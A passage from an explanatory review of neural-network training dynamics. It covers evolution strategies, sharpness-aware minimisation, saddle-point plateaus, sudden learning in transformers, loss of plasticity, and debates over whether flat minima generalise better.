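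This effect lowers the ceiling on the largest eigenvalue, by about 8% in the fully connected network and 35% in the convolutional one. It requires α to be positive, meaning that training would otherwise keep raising the sharpness. By contrast, the drift in Xu and colleagues' model continues along the minima at very small learning rates and can lead to sharper minima. Neither theory covers the case where both effects are strong, so it is unclear which would outweigh the other when a network trains at a large learning rate with very unequal noise across its outputs.

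## What happens when training is made to seek robustness?

Ordinary gradient descent has no term for robustness, so any pull toward flat minima is a side effect of the step size or the gradient noise. Two other methods build robustness into the objective. Evolution strategies (ES) maximise the average score of many randomly perturbed copies of a network, while sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) minimises the worst loss within a small distance of the current parameters. Both have a setting that controls the degree of robustness, which makes its drawbacks easier to see.

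### The average over a cloud of parameters

Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, study a form of ES that Salimans and colleagues had made popular a year earlier. In each iteration, the program makes many copies of the network, adds Gaussian noise of a fixed width σ to all their parameters, and scores each copy. It then moves the parameters toward the perturbations that scored best. If f(θ) is the score of a network with parameters θ, this procedure climbs

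J(θ) = average of f(θ + σz)

where z is a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers. A gradient method climbs f(θ) itself, the score at a single point. The two objectives become the same as σ shrinks to zero.

For a loss instead of a score, the noise raises the average in proportion to the trace of the Hessian, so ES penalises the trace explicitly. In the two-weight model, the average can be worked out exactly:

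½[(w₁w₂ − 1)² + σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴]

The penalised loss is lowest when both weights equal √(1 − σ²). With σ = 0.1 they are about 0.995, and the ordinary loss is only 0.00005. With σ = 0.5 they are about 0.87, and the ordinary loss is 0.031. When σ is 1 or more, the minimum is at the origin, which is a saddle point of the ordinary loss. The penalty also weakens the downhill curvature there from 1 to 1 − σ², so with σ = 0.5 training takes about a third longer to leave the plateau. Too much robustness therefore slows this model's training and raises its final loss.

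### When averaging hurts and when it helps

Lehman and colleagues compared evolution strategies (ES) with a gradient follower on artificial two-parameter landscapes. The gradient follower estimated the slope by changing each parameter by a tiny amount, so it approximated gradient descent without minibatch noise.

On the Narrowing Path landscape, the score rises along a ridge that steadily narrows. The gradient follower reached the end. ES with σ = 0.12 stopped early because too many of its perturbed copies fell off the ridge. It got further with σ = 0.04 and σ = 0.0005. If the ridge has a bell-shaped cross-section of height h and width s, perturbed copies of a point on its crest score about h · s/√(s² + σ²) on average. For σ = 0.12, this average is 0.77 at a point of height 2 and width 0.05, but 0.93 at a point of height 1 and width 0.3. ES then favours the lower, wider point, as in survival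 of the flattest.

The Fleeting Peaks landscape also rises toward a best region, but small local peaks interrupt the climb. The gradient follower and ES with σ = 0.002 both got stuck on the first peak. ES with σ = 0.048 jumped from peak to peak and got stuck on the last, while ES with σ = 0.16 passed over them and reached the best region. Averaging removes features that are narrow compared with σ. If the peaks were a ripple that repeats every 0.2 units, averaging would leave almost all of its height at σ = 0.002, about a third at σ = 0.048, and almost none at σ = 0.16.

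ES can also cross a region with no slope. On a third landscape, a gap where the score was zero everywhere separated the starting region from a better one. ES with σ = 0.18 crossed the gap because some of its copies landed on the far side and scored well. The gradient follower stopped at the edge unless it had strong momentum. But when Lehman and colleagues removed the better region, momentum still carried the gradient follower into the gap, while ES stayed where the score was high.

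So the same averaging slows or stops the search on one landscape and speeds it up on another. Lehman and colleagues say it is still unclear which kind of landscape real problems resemble more often.

### Robustness in a walking robot

They then tested whether ES finds more robust networks on a harder task, in which a network with about 167,000 weights controls a simulated humanoid robot. They trained ten networks with each of three methods: ES with σ = 0.02, a genetic algorithm, and TRPO. They compared the networks at a similar score, about 6,000, which counts as a competent walk. The genetic algorithm mutated networks with noise of width 0.00224 and kept the best 5% of each generation. TRPO uses gradients to make well-rewarded actions more likely and limits how far each update can change the network's behaviour.

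Each network's robustness was measured as the median score of 1,000 perturbed copies divided by the original network's score. With noise of width 0.02, the ES networks kept significantly more of their performance than networks from either of the other two methods. The ES objective should produce this result, since ES had trained with noise of the same width.

TRPO's networks were also significantly more robust than the genetic algorithm's, although TRPO never perturbs the weights at random. This was true even when the genetic algorithm's networks were tested with only the noise used in their own training, which was about a ninth as wide. A gradient method can therefore produce more robust networks than a method that mutates and selects them.

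This doesn't show that gradient descent prefers robust solutions. The comparison had no neutral baseline, such as a random sample of equally good networks, so TRPO may have gained robustness or the genetic algorithm may have lost it. The result might also depend on TRPO's limit on changes in behaviour, which plain gradient descent lacks. Finally, the three methods may have produced weights of different sizes, and the same noise has less effect on a network with larger weights.

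The genetic algorithm's low robustness is surprising, since large populations with many mutations should drift toward robust genotypes. One possible reason is that van Nimwegen's model describes drift among equally fit genotypes, while these networks were still improving. In that case, selection favours the few copies with the highest scores, even if most of their offspring do badly. The genetic algorithm also failed to train with wider mutations, because they too rarely preserved or improved performance.

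ES needed about a million attempts at walking to reach this score, and the genetic algorithm about 62.5 million. TRPO needed 21.5 million simulation steps, which is less experience than ES used unless the average ES attempt lasted fewer than 22 steps. But this gap doesn't measure how much seeking robustness slows the search, because ES also has to estimate from random trials what TRPO computes with gradients.

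Lehman and colleagues note that ES can't protect its networks by reducing the noise, because σ is fixed. A version of ES that adjusts σ during training might reduce it too far, as happened with the mutation rates of Clune and colleagues' digital organisms.

### Is evolution equivalent to SGD?

*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) proves that a class of evolutionary algorithms becomes equivalent to SGD under certain conditions. If the equivalence covered robustness, results about evolving populations would apply directly to neural networks.

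The algorithms in this class test one random change to the parameters at a time and keep it only if the loss falls. The class therefore excludes the form of ES described above, which combines several changes into one step. The theorem requires a smooth loss, a nonzero gradient, a step size that shrinks toward zero, and a number of random trials that grows without limit.

A tiny step of length d, at an angle α to the steepest downhill direction, lowers the loss by about d · |∇L| · cos α. Among many random steps of this length, the one that lowers the loss most is therefore the one with the smallest angle, and with enough trials this angle approaches zero. The algorithm then takes almost the same step as SGD on that minibatch.

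But the number of trials needed grows very fast with the number of parameters. By Kucharavy and colleagues' formula, a random direction in 100 dimensions has about one chance in 10³¹ of falling within 30 degrees of the gradient. They argue that large networks don't need such close agreement, because gradients from different minibatches also point in very different directions. In a small network trained on MNIST, updates from different minibatches of four images were typically about 80 degrees apart.

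To test this, they trained a network with 9,854 parameters by an evolutionary method, using only 20 random trials per generation. Its accuracy rose from 10% to over 60% in about 800 generations. SGD reached about 15% after its first pass through the data, which took over 1,800 updates, and about 85% after another pass. The evolutionary method needed fewer updates to reach 60%, but each trial measured the loss on the whole training set, so 800 generations required about 16,000 passes through the data. The test shows that random search can train a small network, but not that it follows the same path as SGD.

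We can also learn little from the equivalence about drift toward robustness, because the theorem applies where the known causes of robustness are weak or absent in both algorithms. It covers the direction of a single very small step, where curvature has no effect. Steps that small put no practical limit on sharpness in gradient descent, and they make the drift from gradient noise extremely slow. The evolutionary algorithm acts like a single lineage that returns to its parent after every failed mutation, and such a lineage has no tendency to drift toward robust genotypes.

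Kucharavy and colleagues also compared flat and sharp networks that they had trained with SGD on eight of the ten digits. The flatter networks were more robust to corrupted images but did not learn the two missing digits faster. The researchers had trained the flat networks with smaller minibatches and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, so flatness may not have caused either result.

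### How SAM works

SAM protects against the worst nearby change instead of a random one. Its objective is

the largest value of L(θ + ε) over all changes ε of length at most ρ

where the radius ρ sets how much robustness to demand. At a minimum, SAM therefore penalises the largest Hessian eigenvalue, whereas ES penalises the trace.

Finding the exact worst change would be too expensive, so Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, approximate it. Each training step has four parts:

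1. Compute the gradient on a minibatch at the current parameters.
2. Move uphill along this gradient by a distance ρ.
3. Compute the gradient again at the new point, on the same minibatch.
4. Return to the original parameters and take an ordinary descent step using the gradient from the uphill point.

A SAM step therefore needs two gradient computations, while an SGD step needs one. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Chen and Zhou, 2026) also reports that the gradient at the uphill point is often a poor approximation of the direction of the worst nearby loss, and proposes a version that estimates this direction explicitly during training.

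SAM can move along a manifold of minima even without gradient noise. Suppose full-batch gradient descent has stopped at (2, 0.5) in the two-weight model, and training continues with full-batch SAM at η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05. SAM's uphill move keeps pushing the weights off the valley floor, so they bounce from side to side. Each step shrinks w₁² − w₂² by 0.06% to 0.08%, so the weights drift slowly toward the flattest minimum at (1, 1). The bouncing never stops, so a loss of about 0.00003 remains. The title of *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima* (2023) states a similar limitation for SAM as people use it in practice.

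For larger networks, *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022) proves that full-batch SAM first approaches the manifold of minima and then moves along it, lowering the largest Hessian eigenvalue. The proof requires a small learning rate and an even smaller radius.

### What SAM gains for its cost

Foret and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10 and found that its largest Hessian eigenvalue was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it. SAM also lowered one standard network's test error on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%. On CIFAR-100, it lowered another network's error from 19.7% to 14.6%, but a version of that network already heavily tuned to avoid overfitting improved only from 10.6% to 10.3%. In the CIFAR comparisons, they let SGD train for twice as many epochs (passes through the data) and used its better result, so SAM's extra computation doesn't explain the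 gains.

They also trained three networks of different depths on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The table pairs runs that needed about the same number of gradient computations.

| Network | SGD, 200 epochs | SAM, 100 epochs | SGD, 400 epochs | SAM, 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.3% | 22.5% | 22.3% | 21.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 20.9% | 20.2% | 22.3% | 19.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 20.3% | 19.2% | 20.9% | 18.5% |

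On the smallest network, SAM had a slightly higher test error than standard training with the smaller training budget and a lower one with the larger budget. On the two deeper networks, its test error was lower with both. If "better" means performance on new data, seeking robustness usually didn't delay better solutions here, even after accounting for SAM's doubled computation per step.

The gains were much larger when many training labels were wrong. When Foret and colleagues randomised 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 26.2% with SGD and 77.9% with SAM. Fitting such training data more closely harms test accuracy, so a method that resists fitting wrong labels has an advantage.

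### Why SAM can get stuck at saddle points

Near a point where the gradient is zero, take a direction with Hessian eigenvalue λ. At a distance x along it, the slope is λx. Suppose SAM moves uphill by c times this slope. It reaches (1 + cλ)x, where the slope is λ(1 + cλ)x. SAM therefore behaves like gradient descent on a landscape with curvature

λ(1 + cλ)

In a valley, λ is positive and the effective curvature is higher than the actual curvature. *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (2025) uses this to show that SAM has a stricter stability limit than SGD. With η = 0.1 and c = 0.05, for example, the highest stable sharpness falls from 20 to about 12.4. This helps SAM avoid sharp minima but can force it to take smaller steps. According to *Stabilizing Sharpness-aware Minimization Through A Simple Renormalization Strategy* (2024), SAM generalises better than SGD in theory but needs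 a much smaller learning rate.

Near a saddle point, the same formula slows SAM's escape. SAM has to leave along a direction with negative λ, where the factor 1 + cλ is below 1 and weakens the downhill push. If c is greater than 1/|λ|, the factor becomes negative and SAM moves back toward the saddle. *Monge SAM* (2025) gives the example of a saddle with eigenvalues 3 and −3, which attracts SAM when the relative size of the uphill step is 0.35, just above the threshold of 1/3. A maximum can attract SAM in the same way, while gradient descent moves away from both unless it starts exactly on them.

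In the standard algorithm, the uphill move always has length ρ, so c is ρ divided by the length of the gradient and grows without limit as the gradient shrinks. Compagnoni, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *An SDE for Modeling SAM*, conclude that for any ρ, full-batch SAM is drawn to a saddle from any point close enough to it. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Stability Analysis of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, also prove that a saddle can become an attractor.

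In the two-weight model with ρ = 0.05, the region of attraction extends about 0.05 from the saddle at the origin. The point (0.04, 0.04) is just outside this region. Starting there with η = 0.1, gradient descent needs 40 steps to bring the loss below 0.02, while full-batch SAM needs 61 steps, or 122 gradient computations. From (0.03, 0.03), SAM's uphill move passes the origin, and the gradient on the other side pulls the weights back toward the origin. SAM then bounces around the origin forever with a loss of about 0.5, while gradient descent still escapes.

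Compagnoni and colleagues found the same pattern in a linear autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. They started training near a saddle at zero and varied the scale of the initial weights. At a scale of 0.005 or more, SAM started to learn immediately, but at 0.001 or less it did not move away from the saddle.

Gradient noise eventually lets SAM escape a saddle, but the analysis and the simulations on a simple saddle indicate that it takes longer than SGD. The models studied were small, and the equations don't fully capture large learning rates. The result also depends on training coming very close to a saddle. In ordinary training, gradient noise or overly large initial weights might prevent that.

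Some evidence suggests that SAM can instead help training avoid saddles. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) studied image classifiers with few examples of some classes. Standard training often ended where the loss for these rare classes still had strong negative curvature, as it does near a saddle. SAM avoided such regions, especially with a large radius. Rangwani and colleagues had earlier argued that SAM can escape saddles faster, but Compagnoni and colleagues criticised that argument for relying on results derived for SGD. The curvature measurements may still be right, since a saddle for one class's loss need not be a saddle for the total loss that training follows.

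### Seeking robustness only at the end

SAM's drawbacks during the search would matter less if training could find a good solution first and make it robust afterwards. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this by switching from SGD to SAM at different points in training. They kept the initial weights, minibatch order and total number of epochs the same.

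Using SAM for only the last few epochs of training gave nearly the same test error as using it throughout, and reduced the largest Hessian eigenvalue by about as much. For one network on CIFAR-10, one to five epochs out of 200 were enough. Five epochs of SAM would add about 2.5% to the computation needed to train with SGD, whereas using SAM throughout adds about 100%. Using SAM early and then switching to SGD had little effect on final sharpness or test error. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) had already found a clear improvement from using SAM for about the last 10% of training.

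Zhou and colleagues explain the result in two phases. The minimum that SGD reached is unstable under SAM's stricter stability limit, so the run leaves it exponentially fast. It then quickly settles at a flatter minimum in the same valley. Their proofs use a simplified version of SAM and assume that the network can fit the training data perfectly. The earlier study also found that the solutions before and after the switch lay in the same basin, which is consistent with connected minima that differ in sharpness.

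These experiments also indirectly test whether saddle points slow SAM down. If SAM had lost much time at saddles early in training, the networks that used it from the start should have ended up worse than those that began with SGD. They ended up about equally good, so any delay was too small to affect the final test error in these image networks. Saddles might still have slowed the early fall in training loss, which the final test error doesn't measure.

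## Why does training stall on plateaus, and is robustness the cause?

Saddle points can trap SAM, and they also slow ordinary training. The loss may barely change for thousands of steps and then drop suddenly. During such a plateau, small random changes to the weights often barely change the loss either, so robustness might seem to be the cause of the delay.

In the classical theory, most plateaus instead come from saddle points created by a network's symmetries. At these points, all the weights are zero, two hidden units are identical, or a unit does nothing. The theory goes back to analyses by Saad and Solla (1995) and Fukumizu and Amari (2000). Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, later worked out the timing for linear networks.

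### How long training waits near zero

Suppose the two weights of the two-weight model start out equal. They stay equal, and with small steps each grows at the rate w(1 − w²). While w is small, this is about w, so the growth is exponential. Measure time as the number of steps multiplied by η. By the formula that Saxe and colleagues derived, the product u = w² goes from u₀ to u₁ in time

t = ½ ln[u₁(1 − u₀) / (u₀(1 − u₁))]

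If the weights start at 0.01, they reach 0.5 (a product of 0.25) after about 4.1 units of time, or roughly 40 steps with η = 0.1. If they start a hundred times closer to the saddle, at 0.0001, they take about 8.7 units, only about twice as long.

The loss curve is almost level for most of this time even though the landscape is curved, so a level loss curve is not evidence of low curvature. At (0.01, 0.01) the Hessian eigenvalues are still about +1 and −1, as at the saddle. The loss has barely changed because the weights have moved only about 0.014 from the saddle, and at that distance a curvature of −1 lowers the loss by just 0.0001.

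With three weights multiplied together, the growth rate near zero is w² instead of w, so the wait is about one divided by the starting weight. The table gives the time to reach 0.5 when different numbers of weights start small and any others stay fixed at 1.

| Number of small weights | Starting at 0.01 | Starting at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 98 | 9,998 |
| 4 | about 5,000 | about 50 million |

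In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) prove that the same pattern holds for many nonlinear networks. If the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the rest at ordinary scale, the time to leave the saddle is roughly constant for r = 1, grows like log(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows like 1/ε^(r−2) for larger r. The total number of layers changes only the constant factor. For small enough ε, a ten-layer network with two layers that start at scale ε therefore leaves the saddle much sooner than a four-layer network whose layers all do.

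In simulations with one to six small layers, the formula closely predicted the waits at other starting scales after one constant was set for each number of layers. The proof assumes infinitely small steps, a single output and a smooth activation function. It also requires some linear correlation between the inputs and the correct answers. If the answer is x² and x is equally likely to be positive or negative, there is no such correlation, and the theory doesn't apply.

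At the origin of the three-weight model, all second derivatives are zero, so the Hessian can't be used to find a way down. Huang and Deng note that saddles with no negative curvature can exist in networks with more than three layers, and that these may be harder for gradient methods to leave. The plateau is also very robust. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 raises the average loss at the origin by 0.0000005, compared with 0.015 at the solution (1, 1, 1). Both the robustness and the delay arise because the output near the origin is a product of three small numbers, so noise has little effect and the gradient is tiny.

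Better starting weights can remove much of the delay. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks of different depths on MNIST. Deeper networks took more steps to train when they started from the usual scaled random weights, but not when they started from random orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of any signal that passes through them.

### Why one run can have several plateaus

Saxe and colleagues also explain why the loss can fall in stages. In a linear network with suitable starting weights, training splits into independent parts, each of which behaves like a two-weight model with its own target product s. A part reaches half its target after a time of

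(1/(2s)) ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

so stronger relationships in the data are learned first.

Suppose the strong part has s = 1, the weak part has s = 0.1, and both products start at 0.0001. The strong part reaches half its target at time 4.6 and the weak part at time 34.5. The total loss starts at about 0.505 and falls to 0.005 by time 8, when the strong part is nearly finished. At time 20 it is still about 0.0045, because the weak part has hardly begun.

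The second plateau lies near another saddle, where one pair of weights fits its target and the other pair has stayed close to zero since the start. Training reaches this saddle by lowering the loss, and the pair still near zero causes the delay.

This pattern doesn't occur in every network. Rawal and DeWeese find that a network with only one output can learn several features of the target together as it leaves the first saddle. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes proofs that training moves from saddle to saddle in linear networks and in two-layer networks with specific training data, but calls the full course of training in deeper networks an open problem.

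### Duplicate units

Fukumizu and Amari found that points of zero gradient in a small network carry over to larger ones, a result restated in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025). We can enlarge a network without changing its output by copying a hidden unit with its incoming weights and splitting its outgoing weight a into γa and (1 − γ)a. The gradient for each copy's outgoing weight is the same as the original unit's, and the gradient for each copy's incoming weights is the original multiplied by γ or 1 − γ. If the original gradients were zero, the new ones are too. This holds for every value of γ, so one point of zero gradient in the small network becomes a line of them in the larger one. The points on this line are usually saddles, even when the original point was a minimum.

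If two units have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they receive the same gradient at every step. *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (Maleknia and Sato, 2026) points out that such units can never separate, so the network behaves like a smaller one for the rest of training. Random starting weights make an exact match practically impossible, but units can still be similar enough to cause a long delay.

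Saad and Solla studied this delay in networks that learn to imitate a "teacher" network. According to *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026), they found that the hidden units initially play interchangeable roles, and the plateau ends when small differences between them have grown exponentially. In *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021), the plateau in a similar model lasted longer in proportion to the number of hidden units in the learning network. Rescaling the learning rate to match the number of units made the learning curves coincide, so the extra units had only slowed training.

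Some training runs stall permanently. Martinelli and colleagues trained very small networks, with one to five hidden units, until they stopped improving. Without biases (constants added to each unit's input), 10% to 30% of runs ended at points where the network had duplicate units and no small change lowered the loss. With biases, nearly all of these local minima disappeared.

They also found long channels in the landscape where the loss falls extremely slowly. Along a channel, two units become more and more alike while their outgoing weights grow without limit, one positive and one negative. A run in such a channel looks as if it has settled in a flat minimum. The curvature along the channel is close to zero, but the largest Hessian eigenvalue is higher than at ordinary minima and keeps rising. Training can therefore be very slow even where the loss is unusually sensitive to perturbations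 in the sharpest direction.

### Sudden learning in transformers

Small transformers can also plateau for a long time and then suddenly learn a task. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of 16 numbers. The first output had to copy the first number, and each later output had to be the sum of two neighbouring numbers, modulo 17. Each training step used 256 new sequences, so the training loss and the loss on new data were almost the same, and the plateau delayed improvement in both.

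Within about 50 steps, the network had learned the first output but mostly repeated itself in the others. About 80% of its outputs matched the next one. Its internal representations of different positions also became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. Training produced both patterns, since neither existed at the start.

The network was still changing during the plateau. A transformer's attention weights control how much each earlier item in the sequence contributes to an output. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but the share of attention on the relevant numbers rose noticeably. That share eventually rose from near 0 to near 0.8, much more gradually than the loss fell.

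Gopalani and Hu then tested whether attention was causing the delay. Multiplying the attention on the relevant numbers by 10 from the start shortened the plateau and limited the peak similarity to about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened the plateau. When they fixed the attention layer and the embeddings (the network's initial encoding of the numbers) at values from a finished run and trained the rest from scratch, the plateau almost disappeared. Fixing the embeddings alone, or the layers after attention, did not remove it.

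They leave open why attention is slow to learn. The two-weight model suggests one possible reason. The network computes its attention scores by multiplying two weight matrices, the key and the query, and when both are small, each receives only a weak gradient. This would also explain why good values elsewhere in the network don't help. But the plateau appeared in training with Adam, so the timing formulas for gradient descent don't apply directly.

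Similar plateaus appeared in other tasks, including multi-digit addition, applying a permutation and counting how often each item occurs. Copying or reversing a sequence caused only a very brief plateau. When every output had to repeat the first number, the loss had no noticeable plateau, which suggests that the network becomes repetitive early because repetition is easy to learn.

Gopalani and Hu also found the repetition and the parallel representations early in the training of real language models. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the average similarity of the representations rose from 0.4–0.65 to over 0.9 within a few steps. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. These measurements don't show that the same attention bottleneck delays learning in large models.

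Other work also finds that transformers learn some parts of a solution well before others. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) trained models on biographies written from templates. During the plateau, the models had learned the templates, but the weights that represented the people had only begun to change. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses a simplified model of how transformers learn from examples in their input, and matches the first plateau to a flat region around zero with a sharp cliff beyond it.

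*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that when Pythia models gain new abilities also depends on their random starting weights. This is compatible with slow escape from a saddle, where small initial differences determine how long the escape takes. The paper also distinguishes these sudden drops in training loss from grokking, in which performance on new data improves suddenly after the training loss has converged.

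### When a network can no longer learn

A network can also stall because of its earlier training. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) used standard methods to train networks continually, both on ImageNet photographs and through reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. Across many variations in the networks and training methods, the networks gradually became worse at learning until they did no better than a shallow network.

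One contributing cause is that units die, meaning they stop responding. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) trained networks on a long series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels rearranged differently. With a learning rate of 0.01, up to 25% of the units were dead after 800 tasks. Methods that kept units from dying significantly reduced the loss of plasticity, the ability to keep learning.

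A ReLU, a common type of unit, multiplies its input by a weight, adds a bias, and outputs zero if the result is negative. Suppose the input is always between 0 and 1, the weight is 1 and the bias is −2. The result is always negative, so the output is always zero. Changing the weight or the bias by 0.1 still leaves the output at zero for every example. The gradient for both is zero, so training doesn't change them. The unit can recover only if something else changes its input enough to make the result positive.

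Insensitivity to perturbation does block learning in dead units. Even if training doesn't favour these units, they can accumulate because they rarely recover. They resemble the genotypes with 60 ones in Bullock's counting problem, which have many neutral neighbours but none that leads to anything new. However, the network as a whole may not be more robust, since its output depends entirely on the remaining units.

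Duplicate units also limit learning, but they don't necessarily make a network more robust. In the two-weight model at (1, 1), the trace of the Hessian is 2. Copying the hidden unit and giving each copy an outgoing weight of ½ leaves the output unchanged but raises the trace to 2.5. The network is now slightly more sensitive to random noise, but its two identical units still can't learn different things because they receive the same gradient.

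*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) proves that gradient descent, SGD, momentum and Adam can all fail to leave regions with dead or duplicate units. Duplicates can remain trapped even if their individual weights differ, as long as certain sums of the weights match. Dropout can separate duplicates by switching off different ones at different times.

Dead and duplicate units are probably only part of the explanation. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (2026) lists research that links the loss of plasticity to growing weights, changes in curvature and less varied internal representations. It also cites evidence that measures of how varied the representations are can wrongly predict whether a network can still be trained.

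### Does robustness draw training to plateaus?

Comparing two starting points that are equally sensitive to noise tests whether robustness draws runs to a plateau. In the two-weight model, (0.5, 0.49) and (0.5, −0.49) both have a Hessian trace of 0.49, and random noise of any given size raises the average loss by the same amount at both. With η = 0.1, gradient descent from the first point brings the loss below 0.02 in 13 steps. From the second point, the loss falls from 0.775 to 0.501 in 20 steps as the weights approach the saddle at the origin, then takes another 41 steps to fall below 0.02.

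The second run approaches the saddle because its output has the wrong sign, so shrinking the weights lowers the loss. It then leaves slowly because the gradient near the saddle is small. Most runs with small starting weights begin next to this saddle.

A plateau's loss can also be robust to perturbations that make training leave the plateau much sooner. If both weights start at 0.0001, adding 0.1 to each lowers the loss only from 0.50 to 0.49, but it cuts the time for the weights to reach 0.5 from 8.7 to 1.7. Adding 0.1 to one weight and subtracting it from the other doesn't speed up the escape, but most random perturbations have some component in the direction that does. In a population on a neutral network, by contrast, the mutants of robust genotypes tend to survive and stay on the network.

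Plateaus also depend on the training method. In *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, Inoue, Park and Okada compared ordinary gradient descent with natural gradient descent, which adjusts each step according to how strongly the weights affect the network's output. Ordinary gradient descent took longer to separate the learning network's units when the teacher network's units were more alike. With natural gradient descent and a very low learning rate, no plateau occurred. Both methods train on the same loss, so any given set of weights is equally robust under either method, and robustness alone can't explain the delay.

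Methods that explicitly seek robustness can lengthen a plateau, as ES and SAM do in the two-weight model. Minibatch noise can also pull training toward a plateau. *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network* (2020) describes regions created by symmetry that attract runs from more than a few exceptional starting points. *Noise-induced degeneration in online learning* (Sato, Tsutsui and Fujiwara, 2020) reports that, in a network with two hidden units, noise can synchronise them and cause a strong plateau that doesn't occur in full-batch training.

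This is the best evidence that training can drift into a plateau instead of starting near one. But the noise draws the units toward each other, and duplicate units need not be robust. Noise also isn't always harmful, since Sato and colleagues found that an intermediate amount minimised the time to escape a plateau.

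## Are flatter solutions the better ones?

If flat solutions perform better on new data, a drift toward them is progress, even when it makes training loss fall more slowly. Researchers have disagreed since the 1990s about the link between flatness and good performance on new data, which is called generalisation.

### Why flatness might help

The oldest argument for flat solutions is about how precisely the weights must be specified. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight settings where the error stays about the same. Weights in such a region need little precision, so the network has a short description (*Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, 2026). The rise in loss grows with the square of the rounding error, so if the curvature is 100 times lower, we can round each weight ten times as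 coarsely for the same rise, which saves about 3.3 bits per weight. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added that the minimum should be equally flat for every weight, since flatness alone doesn't ensure a short description.

Short descriptions matter because few classifiers have them. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of all images. The probability that it gets 1,000 random training images right is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2⁻¹⁵². At most 2¹⁰⁰ classifiers have a 100-bit description, so the chance that any of them fits the training set while being wrong on at least 10% of all images is below 2⁻⁵². Real networks need far longer descriptions, so this simple form of the argument guarantees little about them.

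PAC-Bayes bounds, a family of theorems about randomly perturbed networks, lead to a similar conclusion. Take a network with weights w, add Gaussian noise of width σ, and use a loss between 0 and 1. In a simple version of the bound, the average test loss of the noisy networks exceeds their average training loss by at most about

√(|w|² / (4σ²n))

where n is the number of training examples, and a small logarithmic term is left out. With |w| = 10 and n = 50,000, this is 0.22 for σ = 0.1 and 0.11 for σ = 0.2. Huang and Deng point out that a flat minimum allows more noise while the training loss stays low, which tightens the bound. But the size of the weights matters too. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) credits earlier work with showing that sharpness alone can't ensure generalisation.

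An upper bound also doesn't show which of two networks is better. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) note that some quantities in such bounds typically correlate with generalisation in the opposite direction to what the bound suggests. According to *Flatness and Generalization* (2026), a bound that covers every minimum whose Hessian trace is below some limit becomes vacuous once that limit is too high.

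Interest in flatness grew after Keskar and colleagues published experiments on minibatch size in 2017. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss within a small neighbourhood of the minimum. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) recounts that small minibatches (32 to 512 examples) consistently led to flat minima, while large ones tended to lead to sharp minima and worse results on new data. In later studies, however, researchers obtained some of the benefits of small minibatches by changing the learning rate or the number of training steps instead.

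### Rescaling changes sharpness but not the network

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raised the best-known objection. In a ReLU network, as in the two-weight model, multiplying a hidden layer's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves every output unchanged but can change the sharpness enormously. A high Hessian eigenvalue or trace therefore can't by itself make a network generalise badly.

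Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition has a different problem, which is that it can make different minima equally flat. In the two-weight model, the loss stays below 0.005 wherever the product w₁w₂ is between 0.9 and 1.1. For positive weights, this region is a strip that narrows as w₁ grows but never ends. Its area between w₁ = 1 and w₁ = 10 is 0.46, and every further factor of ten adds another 0.46, so the total area is infinite. The strip contains every minimum with positive weights, so by this definition they are all equally flat. Dinh and colleagues prove that in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the region around every minimum has infinite volume, provided neither layer's weights are all zero.

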